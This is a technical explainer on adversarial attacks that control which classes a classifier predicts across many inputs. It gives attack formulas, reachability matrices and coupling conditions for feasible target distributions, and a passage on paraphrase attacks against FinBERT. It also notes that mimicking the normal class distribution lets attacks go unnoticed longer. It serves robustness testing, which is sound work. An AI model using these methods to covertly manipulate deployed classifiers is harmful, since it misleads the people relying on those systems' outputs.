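# Adversarial attacks that control a classifier's class distribution

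## From single errors to the class distribution

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. For example, a spoken-command classifier might label a second of audio as *yes*, *no* or *stop*, and an image classifier might label a photograph as *cat* or *dog*. Most modern classifiers are neural networks. For an input x, the network computes one score per class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. The class with the largest number is the prediction, f(x).

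An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a classifier assign it a wrong class. The alteration is often too faint for a person to see or hear. Researchers limit its size with a perturbation budget, ε, and commonly measure it in one of two ways. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel or audio sample, so the adversary can alter every pixel by up to ε. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the adversary can concentrate the change on a few pixels or spread it thinly over all of them.

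The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), one of two early attacks that Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, describe as still widely used, shows how an adversary finds such a change. The adversary has the network's parameters and computes the gradient of the loss L, a number that grows as the network's confidence in the correct class y falls. Every pixel then moves by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

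x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(f(x), y))

The other early attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many smaller steps of this kind and brings the input back inside the budget after each one.

An untargeted attack succeeds when the classifier assigns the altered input any wrong class. A targeted attack succeeds only when the classifier assigns it a wrong class t that the adversary chose beforehand. To target t, FGSM lowers the loss for t instead of raising the loss for y. Every targeted success is also an untargeted success, and Carlini and Wagner left untargeted attacks out of *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) as "strictly less powerful".

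The usual measure of an attack is its fooling rate, the share of inputs whose predicted class the attack changes. Carlini and Wagner instead compare the altered input's class with the *correct* class. They point out that if the adversary will settle for any error, a classifier with 80 percent accuracy then needs no alteration on 20 percent of the inputs. The fooling rate counts those inputs only if the attack changes their predicted class.

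### Two goals at once

The fooling rate depends on how many predictions change, not on which classes they change to. Those classes determine the class distribution, which is the share of a population of inputs that the classifier assigns to each class. Here p denotes the class distribution on unaltered inputs, and q denotes the target distribution, which is the one an adversary wants.

*Extending Adversarial Attacks to Produce Adversarial Class Probability Distributions* (Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, 2023) presents an attack that pursues two goals at once. The local goal is to change the classifier's prediction for each input while keeping the alteration within ε. The global goal is for the classifier to assign attacked inputs to each class i with probability qᵢ across the population of inputs. The paper tests the attack on spoken commands and on tweets classified by emotion. The accompanying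 code, *ACPD*, scores the goals separately, using the fooling rate for the local goal and a comparison between q and the proportions of classes actually predicted for the global one.

One score cannot replace the other. For example, suppose a classifier correctly classifies 300 recordings, 100 of each of three commands.

| | Predicted *yes* | Predicted *no* | Predicted *stop* | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
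| No attack | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0% |
| Attack A: *yes* to *no*, *no* to *stop*, *stop* to *yes* | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| Attack B: *yes* to *stop*, *no* to *stop*, *stop* to *no* | 0 | 100 | 200 | 100% |
| Attack C: everything to *stop* | 0 | 0 | 300 | 67% |

Attacks A and B both reduce the classifier's accuracy to zero. Under A, the classifier still predicts each command exactly as often as it would without an attack, while under B it never predicts one command and predicts another twice as often.

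These attacks move whole classes at a time, so with three equal classes, each class's final share must be a multiple of one third. An adversary who wants 150 *yes*, 90 *no* and 60 *stop* has to split the classes, for instance by sending 60 of the *yes* recordings to *no* and the other 40 to *stop*. Vadillo and colleagues split them at random. For each input, they draw a target class using probabilities from a table called the transition matrix, then run an ordinary targeted attack towards that class.

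The paper gives three motives for controlling the class distribution. An adversary who reproduces the normal distribution can keep attacking for longer before anyone notices, although each altered input is as easy to detect on its own as before. An adversary may also want to bias a total, such as the share of angry tweets in a week, and then the number of wrong answers of each kind matters more than which tweets are misclassified. Finally, some systems use their own predictions to update their estimate of how common each class is, and a false class distribution would mislead them.

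### Other things called a distribution

A class distribution is the share of inputs that a classifier assigns to each class, with each input given a single class. Related research uses the word "distribution" for other things, and its titles are easy to mistake for work on this topic.

A classifier's softmax outputs for a single input also form a distribution, which can be very different from its class distribution. If a two-class network outputs (0.6, 0.4) for every input, its class distribution is (1, 0), because it always predicts the first class, which has the larger output.

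Several attacks target the scores a classifier gives a single input. Zhang and Wu, in *Learning Ordered Top-k Adversarial Attacks via Adversarial Distillation*, force an altered image's k highest-ranked labels to be k chosen labels in a chosen order. They construct a probability vector with that order, then search for a small alteration that brings the network's output close to it. They looked below the top label because a successful attack can leave the correct label ranked just under it. In their test, one version of Carlini and Wagner's attack fooled a 1,000-class network on every image, but the true label still had an average rank of 2.6, so a system that reads the top five labels would usually have found it. Zhang and Wu measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Vadillo and colleagues use the same measure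 to compare class distributions, which makes these easier to confuse with the probabilities for a single input.

Attacks on uncertainty estimates belong with this per-input work. Ledda and colleagues alter an input so that the system reports too much or too little confidence in its answer, whether or not the answer is right. Inflated uncertainty could make a doctor recheck a tumour diagnosis needlessly, and false confidence could lead police to trust a bad crowd count. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) targets models that predict a probability distribution over outcomes for each input, and one of its two attacks reshapes that entire distribution. One altered input is enough to tell whether any of these attacks has worked, but judging an attack on the class distribution requires more than one input.

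In a third usage, the distribution is over the inputs that the adversary might create. *Concept-Based Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues, 2025) fits an image generator to many pictures of one subject, such as a particular corgi, instead of starting from a single photograph. It then samples new pictures, with different poses and backgrounds, from a distribution that favours images that both look like the dog and push the classifier towards a target class. Every successful sample adds to the same class, so the method gives no more control over class frequencies than an ordinary targeted attack.

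### Why the older attacks miss the global goal

An untargeted attack does not specify which wrong class the classifier should predict. At each step, the untargeted version of DeepFool, one of the attacks that Vadillo and colleagues build on, estimates how far the input lies from the boundary between its current class and every other class. It does this by dividing the difference between the two classes' scores by the length of that difference's gradient. It then moves the input towards the nearest boundary, and repeats these steps until the input crosses a boundary and the classifier predicts the class on the other side. Over many inputs, each class's share of the predictions therefore depends on where the trained network's boundaries lie, which the adversary can measure but did not choose.

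*Understanding and Diagnosing Vulnerability under Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reports that an untargeted attack on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, produced an uneven distribution of wrong labels. The classifier labeled 53.5 percent of the misclassified 4s and 39.1 percent of the misclassified 5s as 9s, but only 0.7 percent of the misclassified 6s and none of the misclassified 1s. The proposed explanation is that a 4 can become a 9 while keeping most of its pixels.

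Some of this unevenness cancels in the totals. If the ten digits were equally common and the attack always fooled the classifier, then by those figures the classifier would assign 14.5 percent of all images to class 9 and 8.7 percent to class 8, compared with 10 percent each in an even spread. So a strong preference within each digit can leave a fairly mild imbalance overall, though still one that the adversary did not choose.

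Untargeted attacks on photographs also tend to move inputs into neighbouring classes. *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting* (2022) reports that attacked pictures of cats are mostly classified as dogs, and proposes that this happens because the network's internal representations of the two animals lie close together. The evidence is a two-dimensional plot of those representations, which is suggestive at best because flattening many dimensions into two distorts distances. The digit figures are consistent with this explanation. In *Improving Adversarial Training from the Perspective of Class-Flipping Distribution*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) model which labels flip to which under attack in order to improve adversarial training, which means training a network on altered inputs.

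With more classes, the concentration can become extreme. *Almost for Free* (2026) describes an untargeted attack that passes images through a small filter, a 5 × 5 grid of weights, to fool a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. An even spread would give each class 0.1 percent of the successful attacks. With a fairly visible alteration, 20.1 percent produced the label "swing" and 10.4 percent "mountain bike". With a fainter one, 39.1 percent produced "window screen", and the next most frequent class had 1.6 percent. The two strengths shared none of their five most frequent classes, so weakening the attack gave a quite different, but still uneven, distribution. The filter was fitted jointly to 1,000 images, which may explain part of the concentration. An attack that tailors its change to each image could well spread its errors more widely.

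The choice of algorithm also matters. Vadillo and colleagues ran targeted versions of four standard attacks (DeepFool, FGSM, PGD and Carlini and Wagner's) against the same speech classifier, and counted how often each could move a recording from each class to each other class. PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack reached the wrong classes often and fairly regularly, while FGSM, which takes a single step, reached them sparsely and irregularly. They caution that the attacks were not compared on equal terms. For example, they capped DeepFool at 30 steps, and more steps would have extended its reach. Even so, the result shows that the available proportions depend on the attack as well as the classifier.

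Researchers had a practical reason to overlook this. They often test transferability, which is whether adversarial examples built on one network also fool another. On ImageNet, targeted examples rarely make the second network predict the chosen class. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021) observes that many studies therefore count any wrong answer as a success, without checking which class it was. An adversary with a target distribution needs the second network to predict the planned class, because any other wrong class still achieves the local goal but hinders the global one.

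Targeted attacks let the attacker choose the class each input is moved to, but the standard method makes little use of this control because it gives all inputs one fixed target t. The share of class t becomes its original share plus the share of all other inputs that can reach t within the budget, and the remaining inputs keep their predicted class. Attack C in the table is the limiting case, in which every input can reach *stop*. It also fails the local goal, because recordings already classified as *stop* do not change. With any fixed target, the fooling rate cannot exceed one minus the original share of t.

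Recent theory still considers attacks with a single target class. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) defines the risk of targeted attack in two ways, as the probability that an adversary can push inputs from one given class into another, and as the average of that probability over all starting classes for a fixed target. The average weights every starting class equally to separate the effect of geometry from how common each class is. This is sensible for studying geometry, but an analysis of class distributions must account for class frequencies, since a class that holds 80 percent of the inputs also supplies most of the inputs an adversary could move.

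One older practice, which Carlini and Wagner call the average case, comes closer. The adversary draws each target uniformly at random from the wrong classes. If every attack succeeds and the k classes are equally common, each class loses all its own inputs, gains an equal portion of every other class's, and ends up with a share of 1/k again. The class distribution stays the same even though every prediction is wrong. When the classes are not equally common, the distribution changes. If p is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), uniform draws give (0.1, 0.45, 0.45), because the first class receives half of each small class, and each small class receives half of the large one and half of the other small one.

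So random targets produce a definite class distribution, and the adversary can shift it by making some targets more likely than others. The calculation assumed that every input can reach every class, but this is false when the budget is small. When Vadillo and colleagues draw a class that an input cannot reach within ε, they have to redistribute its probability among the remaining classes. To produce q, the adversary therefore needs to know which classes each input can reach.

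## Measuring which classes each input can be pushed into

A tester can find out which classes an input can be pushed into by attacking it towards each wrong class in turn and recording which attempts succeed within ε. Repeating this for a sample of inputs from every class shows which class changes an adversary can cause. The results depend on both the classifier and how the attacks are run, so the tester first has to make several choices about the attacks.

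Tests differ in how much the tester knows about the classifier. In a white-box test, the tester knows everything, including the network's parameters and the details of any defence, and so can compute gradients. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, call this the most stringent condition for evaluating a model. In a black-box test, the tester lacks the parameters and must either query the classifier or build examples on another network that may transfer. A tester who wants to know the worst an adversary could do should normally choose a white-box test. Vadillo and colleagues designed their method to work with any targeted attack, white-box or black-box. Their attacks on speech use gradients. For tweets, their code defaults to a genetic algorithm and counts its queries to the model.

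The tester also needs a distance measure and a budget ε. Vadillo and colleagues limited the ℓ2 norm for two of their speech attacks, the ℓ∞ norm for the other two, and a normalised edit distance for tweets. The same ε allows changes of very different sizes under different measures. For example, changing each of a recording's 16,000 samples by 0.001 gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.001 but an ℓ2 norm of about 0.126.

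For speech, ε should be small enough that a listener does not notice the change. In their main experiments, Vadillo and colleagues tried eight ℓ2 budgets from 0.0005 to 0.15. Even at the largest budget, the peak of the alteration was on average about 55 decibels below the peak of the recording, and earlier audio studies had accepted anything more than 32 decibels below. Trying several budgets is better than trying one because a class that is out of reach at one budget may be within reach at a larger one. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) uses four ℓ∞ budgets for images, from 1/255 to 8/255 of the full pixel range, while many studies use only 8/255.

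Measuring more inputs per class gives a more precise estimate of how many can be pushed into each other class. If half of a class can be pushed into some other class, the standard error of that estimate is about 7 percentage points with 50 inputs and about 2 with 500. Vadillo and colleagues attacked 1,000 recordings from each of 12 classes, trying to push each recording into the 11 other classes, for a total of 132,000 attempts. They used half of the recordings for measurement and the other half to check the finished attack. The attack still worked well when they measured only 50 recordings per class, but it did worse with 10 or fewer. They warn that the loss could be larger in problems where inputs of the same class differ more in which classes they can be pushed into.

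The remaining choice is the targeted attack itself, which can change the result a great deal.

### The four attacks in the original experiments

Vadillo and colleagues used four attacks that other researchers published between 2014 and 2018. In the formulas below, zⱼ(x) is the score the network gives class j before softmax, s is the input's original class and t is the target class. For attacks that take several steps, xₙ is the input after n steps, starting from the original x.

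The targeted version of DeepFool estimates distances as the untargeted one does, but always moves the input towards the boundary between s and t:

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + (|d(xₙ)| / ‖∇d(xₙ)‖₂²) · ∇d(xₙ), where d(x) = z_t(x) − z_s(x)

The gap d is negative while the classifier scores s higher than t. If t's score is 3 lower and the gradient of the gap has length 6, the estimated distance to the boundary is 3/6, so the attack moves the input by 0.5. The scores are not linear in the input, so this distance is approximate, and the attack repeats the step until the classifier predicts t.

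DeepFool doesn't limit the total change, so the tester has to measure it afterwards and discard any result where it exceeds ε. The update also compares t only with the original class s. In a linear classifier, the first step makes s and t tie exactly. If a third class scores higher than both, the next step has length zero and the attack stalls, unless the implementation overshoots slightly.

The targeted fast gradient sign method takes one step:

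x′ = x − ε · sign(∇L(x, t))

Here L(x, t) is the cross-entropy loss for the target t, which is minus the natural logarithm of the softmax probability of t. The method uses the gradient only at the starting point, so it can fail where the loss curves. It also always uses the whole budget ε, so a larger ε can carry the input past the region where the classifier predicts t. The measured reach can therefore shrink as the budget grows, although the true reach never does.

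Targeted projected gradient descent corrects its direction along the way:

xₙ₊₁ = P(xₙ − α · sign(∇L(xₙ, t)))

The step size α is usually smaller than ε. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the projection P moves any pixel or sample that has changed by more than ε back to the limit. Liu and colleagues note that the search can still settle in a local optimum and that its success depends heavily on settings such as α.

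Carlini and Wagner's attack treats the size of the change as something to minimise:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · g(x′), where g(x′) = max(maxⱼ≠ₜ zⱼ(x′) − z_t(x′), −κ)

The function g compares the target class's score with the highest score among the other classes. With κ = 0, the setting in these experiments, g falls to zero when the two scores are equal and stays there if the target's score rises further. The constant c sets the weight given to reaching the target class relative to keeping the perturbation small, and the attack searches for a good value of c for each input. The attack also writes x′ as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searches over w, which keeps every value between 0 and 1 without a separate constraint. It requires a lot of computation because each input needs a long optimisation. As with DeepFool, the tester must discard results whose perturbation exceeds ε.

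| Attack | Norm limited | Maximum steps in the experiments | How the budget applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted DeepFool | ℓ2 | 30 | Check afterwards |
| Fast gradient sign method | ℓ∞ | 1 | The step has size ε |
| Projected gradient descent | ℓ∞ | 30 | Projection after every step |
| Carlini and Wagner | ℓ2 | 1,000 | Check afterwards |

The choice of loss can affect whether an attack succeeds, even when the steps are the same. Tondi, Pancino and colleagues (2025), in *JMA A General Algorithm to Craft Nearly Optimal Targeted Adversarial Examples*, observe that targeted attacks on ordinary classifiers focus on raising the target's probability, but a high probability does not guarantee that the target comes first. Suppose one altered input gives the target a probability of 0.45 and a rival 0.50, while another gives the target 0.30 and no rival more than 0.25. The first has the lower cross-entropy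 loss (0.80 against 1.20), but only the second is classified as the target. Carlini and Wagner's g correctly ranks the second input ahead of the first.

Liu and colleagues found the untargeted version of this problem in real attacks. One alteration of an image failed because the correct class still led, with a probability of 30 percent against 20 percent for the next class. Another alteration of the same image succeeded, with 57 percent for a wrong class and 35 percent for the correct one. Yet the first alteration scored better on the attack's own loss. Their new attack, SDM, first lowers the correct class's probability and then raises that of the strongest wrong class.

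### What testers use in 2025 and 2026

The usual tool for robustness tests is now AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) calls it the standard benchmark, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) notes that RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models, relies on it. AutoAttack runs several attacks and counts an input as robust only if all of them fail. As *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists them, there are four:

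- Auto-PGD (APGD), a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size, in untargeted form with cross-entropy loss
- APGD in targeted form, with a loss built from score differences
- the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), also targeted, which searches for a small change that crosses a boundary
- Square Attack, which needs no gradients

AutoAttack became popular because it exposed weaknesses in many defences that had looked strong. According to *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), Croce and Hein reran the tests of 49 published defences and measured lower accuracy under attack than the original papers had reported in all but one case. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 defences and 30 points for eight. The same paper treats the fast gradient sign method as a minimum test, because a model that fails against it "cannot be considered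 robust in any meaningful sense". Carlini and Wagner's attack is still used alongside AutoAttack, for instance in *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025).

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks under a common limit on computation. It scored each attack by how close it came, over the full range of perturbation budgets, to the smallest successful change that any attack had found for each image. A score of 100 means that an attack always matched the best result. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, targeted APGD scored 97.6 under the ℓ∞ norm and plain APGD scored 97.5. The fast gradient sign method scored 62.9 and DeepFool 46.8, both among the five worst.

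These results are a good guide to which attacks are weak, but they don't show which is best for measuring reach, because Cinà and colleagues counted any wrong class as a success. Even their targeted APGD runs tried several target classes and kept the best result, whatever its class. AutoAttack's final score also leaves out which class the classifier predicted after the attack. A tester can still use AutoAttack's targeted components, but has to run them separately towards every wrong class and store each outcome.

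### Reachable sets and the matrix R

A class j is reachable from an input x if the attack finds an altered input x′ within the budget that the classifier assigns to j. The reachable set of x contains all such classes, together with the class the classifier already assigns to x. Vadillo and colleagues summarise the reachable sets in a table of counts:

Rᵢⱼ = the number of sampled inputs with f(x) = i that can reach class j

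The entry Rᵢᵢ is therefore the number of sampled inputs in class i. Dividing row i by Rᵢᵢ gives the fraction of those inputs that can be pushed into each other class. Vadillo and colleagues assume that the classifier is right about every unaltered input, so i is both the predicted and the true class. When the classifier makes mistakes, it is better to group the rows by predicted class, because the class distribution is a count of predictions.

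In an invented example, we attack nine recordings, three from each of three commands, and list the smallest change the attack finds that pushes each recording into each wrong class.

| Recording | Towards *yes* | Towards *no* | Towards *stop* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *yes* 1 | – | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| *yes* 2 | – | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| *yes* 3 | – | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| *no* 1 | 0.04 | – | 0.03 |
| *no* 2 | 0.06 | – | 0.04 |
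| *no* 3 | 0.15 | – | 0.04 |
| *stop* 1 | 0.11 | 0.07 | – |
| *stop* 2 | 0.13 | 0.04 | – |
| *stop* 3 | 0.20 | 0.14 | – |

With a budget of 0.05, an attack can push the first *yes* recording into any of the three classes, the second into *yes* or *no*, and the third only into *yes*. Counting the rest the same way gives the first number in each cell below. The second number is the count for a budget of 0.10.

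| From | To *yes* | To *no* | To *stop* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *yes* | 3, then 3 | 2, then 3 | 1, then 2 |
| *no* | 1, then 2 | 3, then 3 | 3, then 3 |
| *stop* | 0, then 0 | 1, then 2 | 3, then 3 |

The rows add up to more than three because a recording counts once for every class it can reach. R is not symmetric. At the smaller budget, all three *no* recordings can become *stop*, but only one *stop* recording can become *no*. None of the *stop* recordings can become *yes* at either budget, which limits how often an adversary can make the classifier predict *yes*.

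R doesn't show which moves belong to the same input. At the smaller budget, its top row counts two *yes* recordings that can reach *no* and one that can reach *stop*. The one that can reach *stop* is also one of the two that can reach *no*, so the adversary can change only two predictions. If three different recordings could each reach one wrong class, the counts could be the same, but the adversary could change three predictions. A tester should therefore keep the full record for each input, which is also required by one of Vadillo and colleagues' four ways of planning the attack.

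Vadillo and colleagues' code stores three tables with one row per input and one column per target class. The tables record whether the attack succeeded, how many steps it took and how large the change was. To study a smaller budget, they filter out the successes that exceed it, which saves a great deal of computation. This suits DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack, which aim for small changes. The fast gradient sign method always uses its full budget, so a tester has to run it again for each budget ε.

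The number of attacks grows quickly with the number of classes, since every input needs one attack per wrong class. With 50 inputs per class, that means 6,600 attacks for a 12-class speech model and about 50 million for a 1,000-class image model.

### Why a weak attack understates the risk

A successful attack proves that the input can be pushed into the target class, but a failed one may mean either that the class is out of reach or that the attack missed a change that would have worked. Each off-diagonal entry of R is therefore a lower bound on the number of sampled inputs that can be pushed from one class into the other.

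Vadillo and colleagues got a sparse matrix from the fast gradient sign method and a dense one from projected gradient descent. Much of the difference is probably due to possible class changes that the fast gradient sign method missed, because it follows the gradient of the loss for only one step, while projected gradient descent follows the gradient of the same loss for several steps. The budgets may also have differed, since each matrix used the largest budget tried for its attack. A tester who saw only the sparse matrix could conclude that the classifier protects certain classes, and would wrongly rule out any class distribution that depends on the missed changes.

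Even an iterative attack can overstate a network's robustness if it runs for too few steps. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 42 pretrained image networks, each with a simple classifier on top. They ran projected gradient descent for 10 steps and then for 200 steps with the same ε. For ViT-B/16, the share of correctly classified images that stayed correct under attack fell from 60.1 percent at 10 steps to 8.4 percent at 200. For DINO ViT-S/16, it fell by only 2 percentage points. Across all 42 networks, the share at 10 steps had almost no rank correlation with the size of the drop (−0.006), so a tester could not tell from the short test which results to trust.

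Huang and colleagues found a warning sign in the short test. For each image, they measured how far the correct class's lead over its nearest rival fell after one step and after ten. They then divided the extra fall between steps one and ten by the total fall predicted from the gradient at the original image. Networks with a higher ratio tended to lose more when the attack ran longer, with a rank correlation of 0.811. The longer test took 41 GPU-hours and the short one about 2, so using the short test to choose which models need the longer one can save computing time. However, they tracked only the nearest rival, and R also depends on moves to distant classes, where the warning sign may work less well.

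An attack's implementation can also weaken it. Cinà and colleagues found that two versions of APGD scored 97 and 39 on ImageNet under the ℓ∞ norm. The first used a loss based on score differences by default, while the second, the original code, used cross-entropy. In another comparison, the original scored 91, while a software library's version, which restarted five times instead of once, reached its query limit and scored 26.

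AutoAttack does not remove the problem. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes Margin Decomposition, an attack that does better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. It handles cases where the gradient of one of the loss's two parts swamps the other and sends the search in a poor direction. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) cites earlier criticism that AutoAttack changes images so much that its examples are easy to detect. That criticism is partly about whether the perturbation budget is realistic, which the tester has to settle separately from the strength of the search.

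A sensible precaution is to run several strong attacks and keep the smallest change that any of them finds for each input and target. Cinà and colleagues built their best result for each image this way, and doing the same for R can only raise its counts. The combined matrix is the right one for judging how exposed a classifier is, but an adversary planning an attack needs the matrix for the attack they will use, because they can't use changes that only another method finds.

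### Population attackability

Robustness researchers more often ask what share of inputs an adversary can flip at all. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, call this share the population attackability and study it for paraphrases of financial news. Their budget η limits how far a paraphrase may move from the original sentence according to a second language model, which stands in for a judge of meaning. For each sentence they estimate

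Z(x) = γ(x) / √Σ(x)

where γ(x) is the distance from the classifier's internal representation of the sentence to the decision boundary, and √Σ(x) is the largest movement towards the boundary that a paraphrase can cause per unit of budget. Z(x) is then the smallest budget that flips the prediction, if the network behaves linearly near the sentence. The population attackability is the probability that Z(x) is below η for a randomly drawn sentence.

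They tested the theory on FinBERT, which classifies financial sentences as positive, negative or neutral. With 185 sentences and up to 40 generated paraphrases of each, the linear estimate of attackability rose to about 0.97 at large budgets. Actual paraphrases flipped a much smaller share of predictions, about 0.11 with four candidates per sentence, 0.31 with 25 and 0.39 with all of them. The search clearly missed some flips, since adding candidates kept revealing more. The linear estimate was also too high, because every sentence needed a larger budget than Z(x) predicted. So 0.39 is a lower bound for these sentences, and the true share is probably below 0.97. Z(x) was better at ranking sentences, as those with low values were much more likely to have a successful paraphrase within the median budget.

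Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also give a bound for interpreting the zeros in R. If n independent attempts all fail, then with 95 percent confidence the attack's success rate is below about 3/n. A zero from 500 recordings therefore means that this attack would succeed on fewer than about 0.6 percent of similar recordings, though a stronger attack could succeed more often.

A tester can use the reachable sets to measure how attackable a sample is, by calculating the share of inputs with at least one reachable wrong class. For Vadillo and colleagues' speech classifier under DeepFool, this share was 3.9 percent at ε = 0.0005, 62.8 percent at 0.01 and 94.9 percent at 0.15.

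The calculation does not work in reverse, because population attackability does not record which classes the inputs can be pushed into. In the invented example with a budget of 0.05, six of the nine recordings have a reachable wrong class, so the attackability is 67 percent. An adversary who wants as many *stop* predictions as possible can get seven, by adding one *yes* and three *no* recordings to the three that already have that label. Suppose instead that each *yes* recording were as easy to push into *stop* as it currently is to push into *no*, and vice versa. The same six recordings would be attackable, so the attackability would still be 67 percent, but the adversary could get eight *stop* predictions.

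## Which class distributions can be reached at all

With a budget of 0.05, an adversary can get at most seven *stop* predictions from the nine invented recordings. The minimum is two, because two of the *stop* recordings stay in that class under any attack within the budget. Limits like these determine which target distributions are possible. A tester who has recorded every input's reachable set can calculate the limits before planning an attack.

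### The condition on a target distribution

Think of the population of inputs as one unit of mass. The adversary can move each input's share of it to any class in that input's reachable set. For a set A of classes, let b(A) be the share of inputs whose reachable sets lie wholly inside A. Whatever the adversary does, the classifier will assign those inputs to classes in A. A target q is therefore impossible unless

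q(A) ≥ b(A) for every set A of classes

where q(A) is the total share that q gives to the classes in A.

This condition is also sufficient, though less obviously so, which means an adversary can produce any q that meets it. The proof rests on two theorems about pairing. Hall's marriage theorem (1935) concerns two groups of equal size in which only some pairs are acceptable. Everyone can have a partner exactly when, for every k, any k members of the first group have at least k acceptable partners between them. Strassen's theorem (1965) is the analogous result for probabilities. *Couplings and Matchings* (Koperberg, 2022) proves a version of Strassen's theorem for finite sets and shows that each theorem follows from the other.

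Koperberg's version starts with two finite sets, a probability distribution on each, and a list of permitted pairs. A coupling is a joint distribution over pairs whose marginals are those two distributions. A coupling that uses only permitted pairs exists exactly when, for every subset U of the first set, the probability of U is at most the total probability of the elements in the second set that can be paired with a member of U.

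The application to adversarial attacks is this report's own derivation. The first set consists of groups of inputs with the same reachable set, each weighted by its share of the population. The second set consists of the classes, weighted by q. A group and a class are a permitted pair if the class is in the group's reachable set. A coupling is then a plan of attack, because it specifies how much of each group goes to each class. Koperberg's condition covers every collection U of groups, but checking sets of classes is enough. If A is the set of all classes that the groups in U can reach, then every group in U is confined to A, so the share of U is at most b(A), which is at most q(A).

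For the nine recordings at a budget of 0.05, the limits are:

| Set A | Recordings confined to A | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| *yes* | 1 | at least 1 *yes* |
| *no* | 0 | no limit |
| *stop* | 2 | at least 2 *stop* |
| *yes*, *no* | 2 | at most 7 *stop* |
| *yes*, *stop* | 3 | at most 6 *no* |
| *no*, *stop* | 5 | at most 4 *yes* |

There are 55 ways to divide nine predictions among three classes, and 21 of them satisfy all these limits. Three of each is possible, for example, but five *yes*, two *no* and two *stop* is not.

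The minimum and maximum share of each class are enough to determine which distributions can be reached when there are three classes, but not when there are four or more. Suppose half of all inputs can reach only classes 1 and 2, and the other half only classes 3 and 4. Each class can then have any share from 0 to 50 percent. The target (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) is within these ranges but impossible, because classes 3 and 4 must have half of the predictions between them.

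A computer can quickly check the 4,094 sets of classes in a 12-class problem, excluding the empty set and the full one. For 1,000 classes, there are far too many sets to check one by one. Koperberg points out that any maximum-flow algorithm can find a coupling instead. The algorithm sends each group's mass to the classes it can reach, and each class accepts no more than its share under q. The target is possible if all the mass reaches a class.

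*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) presents a closely related result used in econometrics, a theorem by Artstein that characterises the distributions one can get by picking a single element from a random set. An adversary does this when it picks one class from each input's reachable set. The same work describes families of sets for which checking the condition is enough. For example, if a set of classes A splits into two parts, and no input that can reach only classes in A can reach both parts, the condition for A follows from the conditions for the two parts.

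When a target q fails the condition, the largest shortfall b(A) − q(A) is the smallest share of inputs that would have to be assigned classes they cannot reach to produce q, by Koperberg's extension of Strassen's theorem. It is also the total variation distance from q to the nearest possible distribution, which is the largest difference between the two distributions' shares for any set of classes. If the adversary wants all nine recordings classified as *stop*, the shortfall is two ninths, and the nearest possible distribution has seven *stop* predictions.

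### How often random targets fail

The speech experiments show how restrictive the condition can be. Vadillo and colleagues drew 100 random target distributions over their 12 classes, with every distribution equally likely. One of their planning methods uses the reachable sets directly, and the strict form of its linear program has a solution exactly when the target meets the condition on the sampled recordings. The table shows how often they found a solution and the share of recordings that DeepFool could push into at least one wrong class. The last column gives an upper limit, calculated below.

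| Budget ε | Recordings with a reachable wrong class | Trials with a solution | Upper limit from single classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 62.8% | 0% | 0.6% |
| 0.05 | 87.5% | 14.0% | 23% |
| 0.10 | 92.5% | 30.3% | 42% |
| 0.15 | 94.9% | 46.2% | 56% |

Even when DeepFool could change the prediction for 95 percent of recordings, more than half of the trials had no exact solution. The figures slightly overstate how often this happens, because each trial used two halves of the data and counted as a failure if either half had no solution.

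Most of the failures come from recordings that cannot be moved out of their own class. Let u be the share of all recordings that are stuck in this way. A target distribution q can be reached only if it gives each class at least the share of recordings stuck there, and these minimums add up to u. If q is drawn uniformly at random over k classes, the chance that it meets every minimum is (1 − u)ᵏ⁻¹. With 12 classes and u = 0.051, that is 0.949¹¹, or about 56 percent. The condition also applies to larger sets of classes, so the true chance of reaching a random target is no higher than this.

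Random targets fail easily because they often give some class almost nothing. The smallest of 12 random shares averages 0.7 percent. At the largest budget, the recordings that the attack cannot move out of a typical class make up about 0.4 percent of all recordings. A target that gives that class 0.2 percent is therefore out of reach, but only by 0.2 percentage points. Many of the failures at this budget are probably about this small. The limits matter much more at small budgets. An attack cannot move the class distribution further from the original distribution p, in total variation, than the share of inputs whose prediction it can change. At ε = 0.0005, that share was 3.9 percent, so every reachable distribution was within 3.9 percentage points of p.

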